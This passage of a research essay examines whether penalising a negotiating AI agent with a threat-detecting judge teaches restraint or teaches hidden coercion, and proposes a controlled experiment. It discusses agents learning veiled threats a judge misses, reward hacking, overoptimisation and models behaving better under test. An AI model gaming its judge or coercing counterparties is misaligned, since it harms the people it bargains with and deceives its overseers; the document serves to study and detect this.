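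The benefit of using several judges of threats depends on whether they miss different threats. Suppose three judges each flag a hint 10 per cent of the time and ordinary bargaining 5 per cent of the time, with independent errors. At least one judge then flags the hint 27 per cent of the time and ordinary bargaining 14 per cent of the time. The difference is 0.13, so with λ = 1 the hint still gets a higher average reward than ordinary bargaining. Raising λ enough to remove that advantage would lower the average reward for ordinary bargaining by 0.22, slightly more than with one judge. If one of the three judges instead caught 60 per cent of hints, the group would flag 68 per cent of them, and hinting would no longer get the higher reward.

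Averaging reward models has a related limit, because it cannot remove a mistake they all share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as a developer averages more models, the result approaches what the policy would learn from the average of all such models. Quadrupling the number of models halves the remaining random error.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, but still shared several mistakes. In best-of-n sampling on the summaries, the summary chosen by the more varied groups beat the original policy's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for the less varied groups and 85.3 per cent for single models. After reinforcement learning against a varied group, the summaries became twice as long, and about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared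 with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data. All the models in the group favoured lists and longer summaries, so combining their scores didn't help.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports a worse result for training on the lower score of two reward models from different families. The trained policy's answers beat the original model's 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 66.6 per cent for a single reward model. The conflicting results suggest that a developer shouldn't assume a second judge will help. In the coding experiments, judges from other companies also lost much of their accuracy on answers from models trained to pass one judge. If judges of threats learned from the same disputed labels, they would probably share even more mistakes.

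### Updating the judge during training

If the agent learns new kinds of threat during training, the judge could learn to recognise them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes R2M, a method that updates a reward model at every training step. The reward model takes as input both the response and the policy's internal activations. Each update trains it to widen the gap in score between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. R2M updates only a small part of the reward model, so it adds little computing time.

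R2M improved results on general conversation and summaries. Adding it to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the share of summaries preferred to a reference from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 per cent in one conversation experiment and 78.6 per cent in the other. The activations appear to matter, because updating only the reward model's final layer without them lowered the result for summaries to 66.9 per cent.

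This is weak support for updating a judge of threats in the same way. R2M takes its new labels from the reward model's own scores, so nothing corrects the model when it scores a bad response highly. If a judge scored a veiled threat as the most acceptable message in a group, the update would reinforce that mistake. Huang and colleagues also didn't test manipulation or coercion. A developer would need new labels from people or from a better judge, particularly for successful negotiations that the current judge scored as harmless.

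Even with new labels, a developer could misread the judge's performance. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, analyse what happens when a developer uses an overall label to check a model that detects only one kind of failure. Suppose a negotiation is acceptable only if it contains neither threats nor lies. As the agent makes fewer threats, a growing share of its unacceptable negotiations contain lies but no threats, and a judge of threats isn't supposed to detect those. The judge's measured performance falls even if it still recognises every threat.

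The performance measure is AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random acceptable case above a random unacceptable one, counting ties as half. If a share s of the unacceptable negotiations contains no threats, a perfect judge of threats has an AUC of 1 − s/2. When s is 0.97, the AUC is 0.515, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Retraining the judge in response could make it less accurate. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs for analysing heart signals, which had to run within a device's limits on time and memory. They started with classifiers that recognised violations of these limits perfectly, then retrained them on outputs from a policy that had learned to respect the limits. When the labels recorded only overall success, AUC on the original model's outputs fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for one type of classifier and by 0.43 to 0.48 for another. When the labels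 correctly recorded violations of the limits, AUC still fell by 0.235 for one of the four classifiers, because the new data contained few violations to learn from. Mixing in outputs from the original model kept AUC at 1.000 in all four cases.

The classifiers were small, and the limits were much easier to define than coercion. But the remedy takes little enough work to use anyway. A developer can keep a collection of old threats, include them whenever they retrain the judge, and measure how well the judge detects threats separately from other faults.

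### Stopping early and limiting drift

The judge can be less accurate if training can't move the agent far from the original model. Suppose the original model makes a certain kind of hint once in 1,000 negotiations, and the developer can accept one in 100. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, the optimal policy stays within that limit if the hint's reward advantage is at most about 0.12. With g = 0.2 and λ = 1, the judge then needs to catch about 13 per cent of such hints instead of 25 per cent. The KL penalty also restrains honest improvements in bargaining, which limits how strong the developer can make it.

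Gao and colleagues found that stopping early has much the same effect. In one run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the gold score stopped improving at about step 370 of 600 while the proxy score kept rising, so the developer could have stopped there without losing any quality. With a much weaker KL penalty, the gold score fell slightly after its peak. A developer has to measure the gold score during training to know when to stop.

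A KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while doing no better than that model by the true measure. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output that mistakenly receives an enormous reward.

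For example, suppose a response has a 1/t³ chance of earning more than t. The policy can raise its average reward by more than 1 by earning over 10 in a tenth of its responses, at a KL divergence of about 0.37. It can also do so by earning over 1,000 in a thousandth of its responses, at a divergence of only about 0.013, so it has to change less when it exploits a more extreme error.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in the two open reward models they tested. The scores for ordinary responses looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. The best result was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible text, so they couldn't rule out more extreme errors.

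The problem can't arise with the reward R = U − λJ as defined here, because U and J both lie between 0 and 1. A developer could reintroduce it by using a judge's raw output, which often has no upper or lower limit, or by rewarding the agent for profit in markets where a few deals bring in huge sums. Capping gains and losses would prevent extreme rewards, but the agent would then have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the caps.

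A bounded reward doesn't make the KL penalty reliable, though. Even the favourable result for errors without heavy tails assumes the errors are unrelated to true quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but has large random errors for middling ones. The responses with the highest proxy scores are then mostly middling ones that the proxy overrates. A judge could have a similar weakness if it recognised plain threats and plainly innocent messages but scored ambiguous ones erratically.

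### The cost of a strict judge

Even if the average false-positive rate is low, the rate may also be much higher for some kinds of honest negotiation than for others. Suppose a fifth of honest negotiations use firm language, and the judge flags 21 per cent of those but only 1 per cent of the rest, for an average of 5 per cent. With λ = 1, firm bargaining has to bring in 0.2 more than soft bargaining to be worth the penalties, which is $800 on the van. The agent would probably learn to bargain softly, and its user would get worse deals from anyone who noticed.

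Some conditional threats of harm are also useful. Suppose a regular customer tells a supplier, "If the next delivery is late, I'll post an honest review saying so." The supplier would be worse off than if the customer said nothing, and the customer gains nothing directly from writing the review, so both a judge of wording and the payoff-based test might classify the warning as coercive. But if the supplier has promised to deliver on time, a fair baseline doesn't include the right to break that promise without anyone finding out.

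The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, describes the ability to punish others as dual-use. It can serve extortion, but it can also be crucial to lasting cooperation, because social norms don't work if nobody can punish violations. The course gives no experimental results, so it doesn't show how much cooperation would suffer if agents stopped warning that they would punish violations.

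The break-even condition shows when they would stop. Suppose a legitimate warning improves the agent's payoff by b on average and the judge flags such warnings at rate w. The agent has a reason to give them only if b is greater than λ(w − f). The penalty therefore has to satisfy

g/(q − f) < λ < b/(w − f)

Let b be 0.1 and w be 0.3, with g = 0.2 and f = 0.05 as before. If the judge flags 90 per cent of threats, any λ between about 0.24 and 0.4 discourages threats and leaves warnings worthwhile. If the agent finds a threat that the judge flags only 10 per cent of the time, λ has to exceed 4 to discourage it, but the agent will give up legitimate warnings once λ exceeds 0.4.

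The value of b may be too low. A review that makes a supplier more punctual also helps its other customers, but the agent's payoff reward doesn't include their benefit. Training on single negotiations would leave out even the agent's own benefit from later deliveries. A developer could add scenarios in which the other side breaks an agreement, and label proportionate warnings as acceptable when training the judge. However, the agent might then learn to present threats as enforcing promises that nobody made, so the judge would need to see the original agreement.

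## An experiment that could settle the question

We can calculate which threats would be worth making, but we have to train an agent to find out whether it would discover them. The proposed experiment would train sellers in a game where a program has access to every payoff, so it can detect coercion without reading the messages. The design is new, and nobody appears to have run it.

### A game with known payoffs

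The seller again accepts nothing below $6,000, and the buyer can pay up to $10,000. The seller has a menu of eight actions it could take if the buyer refuses. Some are ordinary, such as selling to the next bidder. Others harm the buyer at some cost to the seller. For example, hostile advertisements cost the seller $100 and the buyer $2,000. A query to the vehicle registry does similar damage but sounds routine. The seller can use a tool to commit itself to one of these actions at any time. The program then notifies the buyer, and carries out the action if the talks fail. Both agents know what every action would cost each of them. The judge sees the messages, the offers and the name of the chosen action, but not the payoffs.

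The gold standard is the payoff-based test, which counts a negotiation as coercive if the chosen action would harm the buyer and also lower the seller's own payoff. The test would miss a seller that hints at the advertisements but never commits to them. To detect such bluffs, the experimenters can replay the same scenarios with the harmful actions removed. If a trained seller's prices then fall more than an untrained seller's, the trained seller was profiting from the possibility of harm, regardless of what it wrote.

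Game theory predicts how much a threat should earn. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, modelled negotiation as a game. In the version that *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes, each player chooses what it will do if they disagree, and the bargaining solution calculated from those choices sets both players' payoffs. When the players are dividing money, each gets its no-deal payoff plus half of what a deal adds to their combined payoff. If both get nothing without a deal, the seller gains $2,000 and the van sells for $8,000. If the seller has committed to the advertisements, it gets −$100 without a deal and the buyer gets −$2,000. A deal then adds $6,100, so the seller gains $2,950 and the van sells for $8,950. The payoff U rises from 0.5 to about 0.74.

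In theory, the seller's extra gain from a threat is half the difference between the buyer's loss and the seller's own loss if the threat is carried out, so the experimenters can make coercion more or less profitable by changing those two numbers. Language models won't follow the theory exactly, so a pilot with sellers prompted to threaten would measure the real gain. If threatening gained the sellers nothing, the experiment couldn't distinguish the three positions.

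The commitments matter because threats work differently without them. In Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter (2011), *Extortion in the laboratory*, one person demanded money from another over 15 rounds and could punish refusals. Most people paid, and those making the demands punished more often and more severely as they gained experience. If both had cared only about money, the first would never have punished and the second would have refused every demand. A buyer trained on human writing might pay as most people did, and the results would then depend on how closely it imitated people.

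### Five ways to reward the seller

Every seller would start from the same model and practise on the same scenarios, with one of five rewards:

1. The payoff U alone.
2. The payoff minus a penalty whenever a fixed judge flags the negotiation.
3. The payoff minus the same penalty, imposed by a random-error judge. This is a program that knows which negotiations are coercive but makes mistakes at random, as often as the fixed judge does before training.
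4. The payoff minus the same penalty, imposed by a judge that the experimenters regularly retrain on the seller's new transcripts.
5. The payoff minus an outcome-based penalty, proportional to the harm that the chosen action would do to the buyer.

Suppose the penalty is 0.5, the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary negotiations, and making threats gains the seller 0.24 before penalties. Threats then leave the seller worse off once the judge flags more than about 53 per cent of them. The experiment needs two versions of the fixed judge, one that initially catches 90 per cent of threats and one that catches 60 per cent. At first, threats would leave the seller worse off by about 0.19 with the stronger judge and 0.04 with the weaker one. But a seller trained against the weaker judge would come out ahead by 0.06 if it found threats that the judge catches only 40 per cent of the time.

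The random-error judge is the most important control. Like the artificial detectors in the earlier coding experiments, it separates the effect of a judge's inaccuracy from the effect of the agents learning its weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a paper on automatic checkers of model answers, reports that random errors only weaken the training signal, which stays proportional to the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

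The random-error judge must therefore match the fixed judge on both rates, not just on overall accuracy. Suppose a tenth of negotiations are coercive. A judge that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest is 90 per cent accurate. A judge that catches 10 per cent and wrongly flags 1.1 per cent of the rest is also 90 per cent accurate, but its signal is about a ninth as strong.

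The program can supply correct labels for retraining the judge, which gives retraining its best chance of working. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization tended to decrease with each round of reward model retraining, though the gains shrank. Policies that restarted from the original model each round were robust, while policies that started in other ways often failed to recover from early overoptimization. In half of the runs with a retrained judge, the agent could therefore restart from the original model after each round, and in the other half it could continue from its current state.

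The outcome-based penalty needs a deliberate flaw, because if it used the same payoffs as the gold standard, this group would pass almost by definition. The penalty could count only the buyer's losses in the current sale, while the gold standard also counted losses in a later one. The buyer would know about both. The experiment could then show whether the seller gave up coercion or switched to harms that the penalty left out.

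In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) describe a practical training recipe. They trained sellers with GRPO on 128 negotiations per step, eight for each of 16 scenarios, with a KL penalty of 0.04. A 64-step run used 8,192 negotiations. Ten runs for each reward would be sensible, because nine runs against detectors of cheating code, three per detector, ended very differently. If half of all runs went wrong, all three runs in a set of three would look fine one time in eight, and all ten in a set of ten about one time in a thousand.

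With two versions of each of the three judges, the experiment has eight conditions, 80 runs and about 655,000 practice negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar's tests between two frontier models averaged $0.069 per negotiation at list prices. At that price, the negotiations would cost about $45,000, not counting training hardware.

### What to plot, and what each position predicts

At regular points in each run, the experimenters would test the seller and plot the share of negotiations that the original judge flags and the share that are coercive by the gold standard, both against the seller's KL divergence from the original model. The original judge would score every group, including those that didn't train against it. The experimenters would plot payoff separately, so that higher payoffs don't obscure an increase in coercion. Final results alone wouldn't be enough, because *Delay, Plateau, or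 Collapse* (2026) reports that systematic errors in a checker can slow training, stop its progress or make it collapse, depending on the type of error.

| Reward | Agents learn coercion the judge misses | The penalty teaches restraint | The judge should stay out of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff alone | Flags and coercion rise together | Flags and coercion rise together | Both rise, and the judge remains a useful test |
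| Fixed judge | Flags fall, but coercion stays high or returns | Both fall and stay low | The judge becomes a poor test, even if coercion falls |
| Random-error judge | Coercion falls and stays low | Coercion falls about as far as with the fixed judge | The original judge remains a useful test |
| Retrained judge | Coercion returns in new forms between retrainings | Coercion is at least as low as with the fixed judge | The latest judge is a poor test of the seller it trained |
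| Outcome-based penalty | Coercion shifts to harms the penalty leaves out | Coercion is no lower than with the fixed judge | Coercion is low, and the judge remains a useful test |

The fixed and random-error judges provide the clearest comparison. They start with the same error rates, so if coercion is common with the fixed judge and rare with the random one, the seller has learned the fixed judge's weaknesses. If coercion is rare with both, the seller has learned restraint from the penalty. If it is common with both, the penalty was too small or the judges too inaccurate, and the result supports neither position.

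Testing the third position requires a different measurement, of how well the original judge distinguishes each trained seller's coercive negotiations from its ordinary ones. Training against the judge could make sellers less coercive while the judge still misses most of the coercion that remains. The second and third positions would then both be partly right.

KL divergence can't replace the gold standard in these comparisons. One of Tabacof and Joglekar's small sellers failed three of their checks for bad behaviour at a divergence of 0.313. A much larger seller had a higher divergence, 0.437, but passed all four of the checks they had fixed in advance.

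### Buyers the seller has never met

A seller can learn to exploit the particular buyers it practises with. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers were four Gemma models with between 2.3 and 31 billion effective parameters. They trained against GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on contracts with seven to ten terms. Each seller then faced two new buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,152 negotiations. Only Terra came from the same family as the training buyers. Scores ran from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract. The smallest model trained at three learning rates, which control how much each update changes it:

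| Training of the 2.3-billion-parameter seller | Overall score | Score against Terra minus score against Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.422 | 0.051 |
| Standard rate, 104 steps | 0.424 | 0.079 |
| Three times the rate, 56 steps | 0.460 | 0.032 |
| Ten times the rate, 56 steps | 0.473 | 0.175 |

The last seller has the best overall score, about 0.05 above the untrained model. It gained 0.112 against Terra, but its change of −0.012 against Sonnet 5 was too small to distinguish from zero. In negotiations that ended without a deal, it kept making counter-offers without conceding anything. It had also begun leaking fragments of its formatting code into 91.6 per cent of its messages.

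Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that developers should test sellers against buyers from more than one model family. They used only one buyer from each family, so they can't tell whether the difference comes from the family or the individual model. They also trained each seller only once.

Coercion could be just as specific, so the experiment should test each seller against at least two new buyers from each of two families and report the results for each buyer separately. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) suggests training against a varied group of opponents or earlier versions of the same model. It also traces its agents' loss of judgement to a reward that gave zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a bad deal. In this experiment, a sale below $6,000 should therefore earn less than no sale.

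Mistakes in the test software could outweigh all of these effects. An early version of Tabacof and Joglekar's software deleted the seller's messages before the buyer saw them, allowed only half the intended number of turns and used the wrong sampling settings. Fixing these errors changed some scores by about 0.4, far more than any effect in the study. Deliberately removing the seller's messages, as in the used-car experiments, would show whether they reach the buyer and how much of the seller's gain depends on them.

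### Predicting which errors will grow

*CriticHack* shows how good overall accuracy can mask a judge's worst errors. The experimenters trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scored pictures of each attempt. Over five runs, the robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points. Five control runs instead used the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. Their success rate rose by 13.9 points, with little change in wrong-drawer failures. On a real robot, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for the controls.

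Before training, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54 per cent, close to chance. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures could become more common without outscoring successes, because they outscored the weak attempts they replaced.

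This led the experimenters to a rule that can be applied using only attempts by the untrained policy. It predicts that a kind of failure will become more common during training if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. The rule predicted correctly in all nine studies where they tried it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

The rule gives opposite predictions for the van with the weaker judge, depending on how the experimenters group the threats. Ordinary negotiations earn 0.5 minus an average penalty of 0.025, or 0.475. Threats earn 0.74 but lose 0.3 at a detection rate of 60 per cent, leaving 0.44, so threats as a whole should become rarer. But if the judge flags registry queries only 10 per cent of the time, they earn 0.69 after the penalty and should become more common. With the random-error judge, no group of threats has this advantage,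 because that judge flags every kind equally often. The experimenters could generate about 500 negotiations with the original model, calculate the average reward for each harmful action and publish their predictions before training any models. For an action that never appeared in the sample, they would need examples from a prompted seller.

*CriticHack* also reports a fix that resembles the outcome-based penalty. After each attempt, the experimenters copied the simulation, returned the other drawers to their starting positions and had Robometer score the new pictures. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. This supports using a simulator to correct a reward, although it is easier to decide which drawer a robot should have opened than which harms a negotiator should have avoided.

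### Watching what the seller does

Describing some negotiations to the trained seller and asking whether it would make a threat would take less work, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are a poor guide to behaviour. A questionnaire gives the model a short description that highlights the moral issue, and usually a few answers to choose from. An agent has to find the relevant facts among many others, and can combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful plan over many turns.

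They cite tests in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. They call this evidence preliminary, and accept that questionnaires might become useful if researchers showed that the answers matched what agents do. A penalty for threatening messages could have the same effect if the seller learned to write politely but still committed itself to harmful actions. The gold standard would detect this because it depends on the action.

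Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also recommend checking a test on models known to have the behaviour it is meant to detect. Before the main experiment, the researchers could train one seller to use every harmful action on the menu and another to use none. If the measurements didn't clearly separate the two sellers, the measurements would need fixing. This check wouldn't rule out a seller that recognises a test and behaves better during it.

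### What would remain unknown

The most serious limitation is that the result may not hold for more capable agents. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain size, so a small seller's failure to learn hidden threats would be weak evidence that a large one wouldn't learn them. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. Greater capability could therefore either increase or decrease coercion.

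Running the experiment at several model sizes would help, but the results would be hard to compare. At the standard learning rate, Tabacof and Joglekar's training improved the 31-billion-parameter seller by 0.078 and the smallest by 0.001. Tripling the rate raised the smallest seller's gain to 0.037, so part of the difference arose because the standard rate suited the larger models better. A small seller might appear restrained because it had barely learned to bargain.

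The results might also not extend to coercion outside the game. The seller chooses from a menu that lists the available harms and their costs, whereas a real agent would have to think of them. The buyer knows that every commitment is binding, which is rare in practice. The game also sets the fair baseline in advance, so it can't test how a judge would handle disputed cases like the supplier's two-year contract.

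Oesterheld and colleagues' 101 threat scenarios could provide a first test outside the game, but they are written descriptions, so they have the weaknesses of a questionnaire. Researchers would have to turn them into working environments where the trained agent plays the threatener and has tools to carry out its threats. They would also need many negotiations in each new setting, because when Tabacof and Joglekar tested each seller on 128 negotiations in a type of sale it hadn't practised, the uncertainty was about as large as the effects they were looking for.
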